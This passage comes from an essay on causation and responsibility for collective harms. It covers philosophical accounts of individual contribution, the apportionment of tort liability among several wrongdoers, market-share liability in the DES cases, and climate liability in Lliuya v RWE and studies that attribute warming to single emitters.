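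Wieland and van Oeveren suggest that you don't need to help in this sense. Your pint adds to the water in the cart, and the water relieves the men's thirst, so you take part in relieving it. Nefsky responds by describing a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Two starving hikers are waiting for food. If the machine already contains eight dollars, another dollar adds to the money but buys nothing, and it is hard to see any reason to put it in.

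The example works well against Wieland and van Oeveren, but Nefsky also needs to explain why only the pint is progress, since neither the dollar nor the pint changes what anyone gets to eat or how thirsty anyone feels. One answer is that people are still deciding whether to contribute, and the men may go thirsty because too few people contribute. But if three more people might each put a dollar in the machine, the first dollar also has a point, because it now has a chance of making a difference. The pint is supposed to matter even without such a chance.

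Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if we sometimes have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it isn't the one Nefsky identifies. Nefsky still seems right that a person with a pint of water wants to know how giving it would help the men, and that an answer about anything else wouldn't address that question.

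### Finding a causal link for each person

We can ask who contributed to a harm without asking whose contribution made a difference. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took this approach to voting in 1999, arguing that citizens have reason to vote because they are causally responsible for the result. In *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, Nick (2021) uses the NESS test to support a similar view.

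Officials count votes one after another, so once a candidate has enough votes to win, later votes might not seem to be causes of the win, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle if it flew past after the bottle was already broken. Goldman answers that elections conventionally ignore the order and treat all votes equally. Nick accepts this for systems that announce a winner only after counting every vote. If officials declared the winner as soon as someone had enough votes, the votes they counted afterwards would not be causes. A person who cast one of those later votes for a dangerous candidate could still deserve blame for risking that candidate's election.

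Nick also thinks the test implies that many non-voters are causes. Suppose a town has 100 citizens, and a candidate wins by 40 votes to 30 while 30 people stay at home. The 40 votes for her and any 21 of the abstentions guarantee her victory, because only 39 people are left to vote against her. With only 20 abstentions, 40 people could vote against her and force a tie. Each abstention is therefore necessary to some sufficient set, which is all the test requires.

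Nick considers this an advantage, since it lets us hold people responsible for failing to vote. But the test for being a cause is so easy to meet that someone who was unconscious in hospital meets it, as does someone who stayed at home out of laziness. As Nick says, responsibility also requires that people act voluntarily and have some awareness of what might result.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, tries to connect causation more closely with reasons to act. He proposes that an act can make an outcome more secure even when the outcome would occur anyway. Suppose it takes forty people walking across a lawn to ruin it, and fifty do. Eleven of them would have had to keep off the grass to save it. If you walk across too, twelve people would have had to keep off, so in that sense you have made the lawn's ruin more secure.

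On Gunnemyr's account, you have a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure, provided that the outcome occurs in some relevant possibilities but not others. This notion of security resembles Chockler and Halpern's count of the changes needed before an outcome depends on an act, but Gunnemyr uses it to explain what we should do. On this account, each torturer has a reason not to press his button, because pressing it makes the victims' pain more secure.

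Whether you have a reason to walk round the lawn depends largely on which possibilities are relevant. If everyone is certain to take the short cut, it is unclear whether we should consider a situation where twelve people don't. Someone who thinks we should will conclude that you have a reason, and someone who disagrees will conclude that you don't. Gunnemyr acknowledges that our conflicting intuitions come from different perspectives, and argues that the perspective on which we have a reason is often more accurate.

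He gives a separate account of blame, on which you are blameworthy for an outcome if and only if a poor quality of will on your part, such as not caring enough about the outcome, caused it. Someone who runs across the lawn to reach an injured child makes the lawn's ruin just as secure as anyone else who crosses it does, but isn't to blame for the ruin.

### Complicity without causing

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks we should look at what each participant intended instead of looking for a causal link between each participant and the harm. In his 2000 book on complicity, he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen. The destruction would have been much the same if any one of them had not taken part, so on his view no individual airman made a difference to the evil that occurred. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intended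 to do his part in what the group was doing.

This account mainly addresses responsibility. As an account of reasons to act, it faces a dilemma that Nefsky illustrates with the water cart. If your pint won't help the thirsty men, it is unclear why pouring it into the cart counts as doing your part. If expressing solidarity is enough to do your part, you could do it by waving a supportive banner and keeping the water.

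The philosopher Björn Petersson argues that Kutz was too quick to give up causation as a condition of responsibility. Even if no airman made a difference to whether Dresden burned, an individual airman may still have been a cause of it. The NESS test supports this reply, because under it an airman whose bombs started fires is a cause even if the other bombs would have been enough to destroy the city.

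Petersson also points to harms that people produce without any common project. Overfishing destroyed the cod stock off Newfoundland, and the stock would probably have collapsed even if one trawler had stayed in port. Each fisherman was trying to make a living, not to take part in a collective effort. If surplus causes don't make anyone responsible, and only people who intend to participate can be complicit, then nobody was responsible for the collapse. The same problem arises for greenhouse gas emissions, since people who drive to work don't see themselves as taking part in an effort to warm the planet.

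The two philosophers disagree most clearly about people who join in but contribute nothing to the harm. Petersson describes a blind neo-Nazi whose mother secretly replaces his badges with harmless symbols. He joins a march that provokes some violence, but his cheerful appearance reduces it. Petersson would blame him for trying to cause trouble, but not for the violence. This seems right, because although his intentions may be as bad as the other marchers', intentions alone don't connect him to the violence the march provoked.

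### Emissions and a flooded island

The dispute about individual emissions combines most of these problems. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland report that John Nolt divided the expected harm from Americans' emissions by the number of Americans and concluded that the average American is responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. Barry and Øverland object that any one American could vanish without saving those two people. Nolt's figure is a share of a total, like the 20 lives credited to each rescuer, and it doesn't measure what one American would achieve by cutting emissions.

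They also discuss John Broome's argument that emissions over a whole lifetime, which come to around 800 tonnes for an adult in a rich country, very probably do make a difference to someone. Even if he is right, there will be many other harms that would occur whatever that person did. To find out whether it is wrong to contribute to these, Barry and Øverland imagine that Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake, and the rising water drowns Robinson. There are three versions:

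| Version | Would Robinson have lived if Tom had not acted? | Could Tom's waste have helped to drown him? |
|---|---|---|
| All 51 loads are necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer loads are enough | No | Yes |
| Tom acts after Robinson has drowned | No | No |

Tom clearly has a strong reason to stop in the first version, and Robinson's safety gives him no reason to in the third. The dispute is about the second version, in which Tom knows that Robinson will drown whatever Tom does. Kagan's appeal to a small chance of making a difference therefore doesn't apply.

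A sceptic would say that Tom has no reason to stop, because he benefits himself and makes nobody worse off. If this sounds callous, the sceptic can reply that in real life we are rarely so sure that an act will make no difference. Barry and Øverland take this view seriously but point out a problem. If we could still rescue Robinson by imposing some burden on the 51 people, it would seem fair to demand much more of them than of an innocent bystander, which is hard to explain if none of them is doing anything wrong.

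They reject the NESS test as a basis for Tom's reason to stop, arguing that it would count a rock that arrived too late as a cause of a broken window. This isn't a good objection to Wright's version of the test, which requires every step of the causal process to take place. A better objection is that the test shows only whether Tom's waste contributed, and he needs to know how strong his reason to stop is.

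They propose that this depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely Tom is to be among the people who bring it about. If it takes 40 loads to flood the island and Tom doesn't know when his will arrive, he has a 40 in 51 chance (about 78 per cent) of being among the first 40. If one load is enough, his chance of being first is only 1 in 51.

They think his reason not to dump the waste is also weaker than it would be if Robinson's life depended on him. Tom may dump it to save another person from drowning if Robinson will die anyway, but not if his load would make the difference. Even if Robinson will die anyway, Tom shouldn't dump it merely to help a neighbour tidy her garden.

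The proposal explains why the sceptic's conclusion seems too permissive, but it makes the strength of Tom's reason to stop depend on timing. If the loads arrive one by one, his reason gets weaker as more people join in, because he is less likely to be among the first 40. If they all arrive together, Barry and Øverland say that every load contributes, with about 78 per cent of each going towards the flood. Tom is then certain to be among those who drown Robinson, however many others there are. It is strange that he has a stronger reason to stop just because everyone tips their waste at once.

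Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so emissions seem closer to loads that arrive together. If so, a driver can't expect her contribution to come too late, and the number of other drivers doesn't weaken her reason to take the bus in the way Barry and Øverland describe. Their proposal would then give her some reason to take it even if no flood depends on her choice, though the reason may be very weak because a single journey adds so little.

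The driver has a reason to take the bus even if no one has established that she is responsible for a particular flood. She would be responsible for a flood only if her emissions were among its causes and she could have foreseen that they might contribute to such harm. Similarly, if Tom's load arrived after the island was under water, he took a wrongful risk but did not help to drown Robinson.

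## Dividing the cost of the harm

Suppose all 51 people who shovelled waste into the lake helped to drown Robinson, and his family sues them for the £510,000 he would have earned. On Zimmerman's view, each of the 51 can be as responsible for the death as someone who drowned Robinson alone. But the family can't collect £510,000 from every one of them, because compensation makes up for a loss, so the payments should add up to that loss.

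Responsibility has no fixed total, and assuming that it does is the pie fallacy. Punishment has no fixed total either, so a court that convicts both shooters in Two Assassins of murder doesn't have to halve their sentences. But compensation does have a fixed total, so degrees of responsibility don't determine by themselves what each person should pay. We also need a rule for dividing the loss, and another for what happens when someone can't pay.

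### When one wrongdoer is insolvent

Three companies, X, Y and Z, carelessly let chemicals run into a stream, and the mixture wipes out a trout farm worth £100,000. If any one of them had been careful, the trout would have lived. A court decides that X should bear 50 per cent of the cost, Y 30 per cent and Z 20 per cent, but X is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, each company is liable to the farmer for the whole loss. The farmer could collect the full £100,000 from Z, but he can't collect more than that in total. Z may then have what FindLaw calls a right of contribution, which lets a defendant who has paid too large a share recover money from the others. X can't pay, so suppose that Y and Z divide X's share in the ratio of their own shares, 3 to 2.

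Under proportionate liability, each company is liable only for its own share, and the farmer has to do without X's.

| | Joint and several | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| X pays | £0 | £0 |
| Y pays | £60,000 | £30,000 |
| Z pays | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| The farmer receives | £100,000 | £50,000 |

If X were solvent, the companies would end up paying £50,000, £30,000 and £20,000 under either rule, and joint and several liability would only save the farmer the trouble of pursuing all three. The choice of rule matters most when a wrongdoer is insolvent, has disappeared or is beyond the reach of the court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law commonly imposes joint and several liability in ordinary cases where several wrongful acts were each necessary for the harm.

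### The whole loss or part of it

In 1988, Wright defended joint and several liability by arguing that each wrongdoer caused the whole of an indivisible harm. Z's discharge was necessary for the death of all the trout, not just a fifth of them, and if the other chemicals had seeped naturally out of the ground, Z would have owed the farmer £100,000. On this view, the 20 per cent figure only compares Z's responsibility with that of X and Y, and isn't the proportion of the loss that Z caused. The companies can use it to divide the compensation among themselves.

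The argument is strong when the victim is innocent. Someone has to bear X's unpaid £50,000, and Z helped to destroy the farm while the farmer did nothing wrong. The argument is weaker if the farmer was careless too, because his carelessness may also have been necessary for the whole loss. If the court puts 20 per cent of the fault on him, 40 per cent on X, and 20 per cent each on Y and Z, the farmer can claim £80,000, but X can't pay his £40,000 share. Some American states divide an unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The farmer, Y and Z would each absorb a third of X's share, about £13,300, and the farmer would receive about £66,700. That seems fairer than making either the farmer alone or Y and Z alone bear X's whole share.

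In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman argues that a wrongdoer should be liable for a loss only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to causing it. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that someone who wrongs another person must put right what they did to that person. Wright starts from the same idea but thinks Z caused the loss of the farm, whereas Kaiserman thinks the three companies caused it together and Z only contributed. On Kaiserman's view, making Z pay for the whole loss therefore requires it to put right more than it did.

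The obvious objection is that the victim may not be fully compensated, even when every wrongdoer can pay, because Kaiserman also counts the contributions of natural events. He again uses the crash in which a driver's drunkenness contributed to degree 0.82 and a rainstorm to degree 0.18. (The article first printed these figures the wrong way round, and Kaiserman later corrected them.) If the crash cost a pedestrian £100,000, the driver would owe about £82,000 and the pedestrian would bear the rest.

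It is hard to see why the victim, rather than the drunk driver, should pay the share of the cost assigned to the rain. A defender of this division could reply that wrongdoers don't owe their victims protection from bad weather, and that insurance or a public fund should cover that share, but not every victim has insurance. What the driver owes would also depend on a probability that courts can rarely estimate well. If the probability of a crash given the rain had been 0.4 instead of 0.2, he would owe only about £69,000 for the same driving.

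Kaiserman's principle doesn't always reduce what a wrongdoer owes. A would be liable for the whole loss in Two Assassins, where A's shot was a complete causing of V's death, but for half in Hardy Victim if the assassins were equally likely to fire. If B has fled, V's family would recover half as much in Hardy Victim, only because V was harder to kill.

The law has been moving towards dividing liability. Barker (2024), in *Apportionment in Private Law*, attributes this partly to subtler intuitions about relative moral responsibility, and partly to politics and pressure from powerful lobbies. A well-insured defendant has a reason to prefer proportionate liability whatever the truth about causation, so the trend is poor evidence that Kaiserman is right about what wrongdoers owe.

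### Comparing faults

Courts usually set each party's percentage of responsibility by comparing how badly the parties behaved. The trial judge in March v Stramare could divide responsibility 70 to 30 between the drunk driver and the people responsible for the parked truck without finding that the driving was 70 per cent of the cause.

Comparative fault doesn't measure causation, because a person's share of the loss can change while the physical events stay the same. Suppose two cars collide and injure a cyclist. One driver was slightly over the speed limit and the other was drunk, and a court divides the loss 10 to 90. Now suppose the cars moved in exactly the same way, but the second driver was sober and had a seizure that nobody could have predicted. He is no longer at fault, so the first driver's share rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

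Causation can affect the percentages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that American courts may consider the strength of each party's causal connection to the harm as well as the degree of fault. This matters most under strict liability, where a defendant can be liable without being at fault. If a defective ladder collapses under someone who has carelessly overloaded it, a court that compares faults is comparing a careless user with a manufacturer that may be blameless.

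In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld hopes to avoid comparing unlike things by asking which cause was more important. He recognises that "more important cause" has several meanings, and he combines two of them. One compares how similar things would have been without each cause, and the other comes from a model American statute on comparative fault. Courts may find this method workable, but they would still face the choice between measures of causal contribution that troubled Sartorio and Baron and colleagues.

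When all the parties were at fault, courts can divide the cost by comparing how much each was at fault, without measuring how much each contributed to the harm. If a speeding driver and a drunk driver both caused a cyclist's injury, it seems fair for the one who behaved worse to pay more.

### When nobody can show who caused which injury

Each wrongdoer discussed so far was a cause of the harm, but in the American DES cases, most of the companies that paid had probably done nothing to the woman suing them.

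DES is a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women for decades to prevent miscarriages. Some of these women's daughters later developed cancer. Many companies had sold the same drug, and after so many years a daughter often could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took. Under the but-for test, she would lose against every company, even if all had been negligent.

In Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California adopted market-share liability. If the plaintiff sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, each would owe a part of her loss proportional to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that caused her injury.

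Suppose 1,000 daughters each lose $100,000, and one company sold 10 per cent of the pills. If all the pills were equally dangerous, the company injured about 100 of the women and did about $10 million of harm. Under market-share liability, it pays each of the 1,000 women $10,000, for a total of $10 million. That roughly matches the harm it caused, but for each woman there is a 90 per cent chance that the company did not cause her injury.

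In Hymowitz v Eli Lilly (1989), New York's highest court went further. Wright and Puppe report that the court would not let a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy escape liability by proving that it had not caused a particular plaintiff's injury, because this would disrupt the proportional scheme. The rule keeps a company's total payments in line with the harm it caused, though it sounds unjust. If the company with a tenth of the market could prove its innocence in 400 of the 1,000 cases and paid $10,000 in each of the other 600, it would pay only $6 million for $10 million of harm. A court could instead raise the company's share in the remaining cases, but it would have to recalculate the shares whenever new records turned up.

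Market-share liability is more accurately described as a charge for creating risk than as a charge for causing harm, though the two amounts are close when there are many victims. With 1,000 victims, they are almost the same. With only ten, a company that sold a tenth of the pills would have about a 35 per cent chance of having injured none of them, and it would still have to pay. Under the New York rule, it would have to pay even if it could prove that it had injured none of them.

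Wright and Puppe call such schemes "second-best" justice for cases where causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove. Kaiserman's principle doesn't support them either. A company with a tenth of the market had a one in ten chance of having caused a given woman's cancer, which is different from having contributed to it to degree 0.1. If another company made the pills, the first company contributed nothing.

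### Lliuya v RWE

Climate change raises a different problem because even a very large emitter accounts for only a small part of total emissions. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so nobody has to work out whose emissions reached a particular glacier.

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE. He said that melting glaciers were filling a lake above the city and that a flood could reach his house. According to Climate Case Chart's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*, he asked RWE to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood protection, to match the company's estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1751. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the sum at roughly €17,000.

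RWE's share of the global total fell during the ten years of litigation, from an estimated 0.47 per cent to 0.38 per cent. The law firm CMS reports in *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* that Lliuya's lawyer therefore declared the difference of 0.09 percentage points settled.

The regional court in Essen had dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that RWE had not caused the risk of flooding because the risk would remain without RWE's emissions. This reasoning applies the but-for test in the usual way, and it would excuse every other emitter too.

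The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed with the Essen court on the law. In its judgment of 28 May 2025, it treated RWE's emissions, as Lliuya had described them, as a necessary condition of the harm, and held that the presence of other contributors did not change this. One way to reconcile the two views is to describe the harm more precisely. The lake might threaten Huaraz without RWE's emissions, but it would hold slightly less water. As with the firing squad, however, such a precise description makes every contributor a cause, including anyone who has driven a car.

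The court needed another way to exclude motorists, and found one in German law's requirement that a contribution be significant. RWE argued that 0.38 per cent was too little. The court replied that a contribution should be measured against the others, and by that standard RWE's was large. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, notes that RWE describes itself as Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide. It also puts RWE's share of all carbon dioxide emissions, not just industrial ones, at 0.24 per cent.

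The comparison keeps motorists from being held liable, but it makes a company's liability depend on how other companies divide up the rest of the emissions. If a single company had produced half of the total, RWE's emissions would look much less significant, though they would have had the same effect on the glacier. This dependence may be tolerable in a rule about liability, but it would be strange in an account of what RWE caused.

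The court also held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its permits did not oblige Lliuya to put up with a threat to his property. He still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about one per cent and expected any such flood to be only a few centimetres deep there.

Because the claim failed at this point, the court never had to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting, or by how much, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. The court's remarks on liability were also unnecessary for its decision, so Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) describes them as non-binding. The ruling still establishes that a German appeal court accepts such claims in principle.

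Even if Lliuya had won, RWE would have paid less than a two-hundredth of the cost, and he would have had to sue hundreds of other emitters in many countries to recover the rest. Joint and several liability would let him collect everything from RWE. But it is hard to accept that a company with 0.38 per cent of emissions should pay for the whole project and then seek contributions from the other emitters, though Wright's argument is much easier to accept in the case of three companies and a trout farm.

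### Removing one company from a climate model

Lliuya's claim set RWE's share of the cost equal to its share of emissions. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) describes an older proposal that starts with how much warming has raised the risk. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, it accounts for two thirds of the present risk, so emitters together would owe two thirds of the damage. A company with 0.38 per cent of emissions would then owe about 0.25 per cent of the damage.

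Callahan and Mankin think courts may prefer evidence that satisfies the but-for test. Their method estimates what would have happened without one company's emissions:

1. They run a simple climate model with the world's actual emissions, and again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is the warming due to that company. They repeat this with 1,001 versions of the model to allow for uncertainty.
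2. They use 80 simulations from more detailed models to estimate how much this warming raised the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. They estimate how much the extra heat reduced each region's income, using past data on heat and economic growth. Regions recover within two or three years of a heatwave, and the calculation allows for this.

The first step attributes about 0.025°C of the warming in 2020 to Chevron, out of a total of more than 1°C. The last step attributes to Chevron $1.98 trillion in worldwide losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 per cent range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies in the data, the loss is $28 trillion.

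The estimates are less certain for single events. Chevron's emissions account for about $2.8 billion of losses from the Russian heatwave of 2010, but the estimates range from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. A court would therefore have much weaker evidence that Chevron's emissions harmed Russia that year than that they caused harm worldwide over thirty years.

The results also depend on when we start counting. An emitter with 5 per cent of global emissions accounts for $4.2 trillion of losses if we count from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977 and $2.5 trillion from 1990. If companies are liable only for what they emitted after they should have known the danger, a court has to choose the start date, because we can't get it from the climate model.

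The method also differs slightly from the but-for test, because it removes a company's emissions and leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. If Chevron had never existed, other companies might have sold much of the same oil, and the world might have warmed almost as much. Callahan and Mankin deliberately leave out this possibility. That seems right, because a rival who would have sold the oil is like an assassin who would have fired if A had not. Such a backup can make Chevron's emissions fail the but-for test, but it doesn't show that they did no harm.

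### Why the removals may not add up

Removing each company in turn and treating the results as shares of the total loss works only if losses grow in proportion to emissions. Suppose three companies each emit 10 units of a gas, and the total loss is £90 million. The table shows three ways the loss might depend on emissions.

| How the loss grows | Loss with all three | Loss with any two | Loss due to each, by removal | Sum |
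|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to emissions | £90m | £60m | £30m | £90m |
| With the square of emissions | £90m | £40m | £50m | £150m |
| All at once, when emissions reach 20 units | £90m | £90m | £0 | £0 |

In the second row, the first 10 units do £10 million of damage, the next 10 do £30 million and the last 10 do £50 million. Removing any company takes away the last and most harmful 10 units, so each appears to have done £50 million of damage. If they all paid that much, they would overcompensate the victims. In the third row, the harm is overdetermined, and removing a company gives the same result as the but-for test does for the three walkers who lift a tree trunk.

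The Shapley value avoids both results because it averages the loss each company adds over all the orders in which the companies might arrive. In the second row, each company's share is £30 million, the average of £10 million, £30 million and £50 million. The shares always add up to the total loss, but only because we have chosen a rule that ensures this. A simulation with one company missing gives us the difference in loss with and without that company, and we need a further argument to get from such differences to what each company should pay.

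Callahan and Mankin find that worldwide heat losses rise almost in a straight line, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of emissions, so adding up emitters' separate contributions overstates their combined contribution only slightly. The five largest emitters account for about $9.4 trillion when we remove them one at a time and add up the results, and about $9 trillion when we remove them together. The same emissions can still be counted twice, because Callahan and Mankin assign the emissions from burning coal to the company that extracted it, while Lliuya assigned RWE the emissions from the coal it burned. If RWE burned coal that one of these companies extracted, removing either company would remove the same carbon dioxide, and a court that billed both in full would charge for it twice.

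The cost of flood protection is much less likely to rise in proportion to emissions. A city either needs a stronger dam or it doesn't, and removing RWE's 0.38 per cent of the world's emissions would probably not change that or make the dam 0.38 per cent cheaper. If each emitter owed only the cost that removing its own emissions would avoid, RWE and every other emitter might owe nothing, leaving the people of Huaraz to pay for the dam. Lliuya's claim avoids this by dividing the whole cost according to emissions. That can be a fair way to share the cost even though 0.38 per cent isn't the difference RWE made to it.
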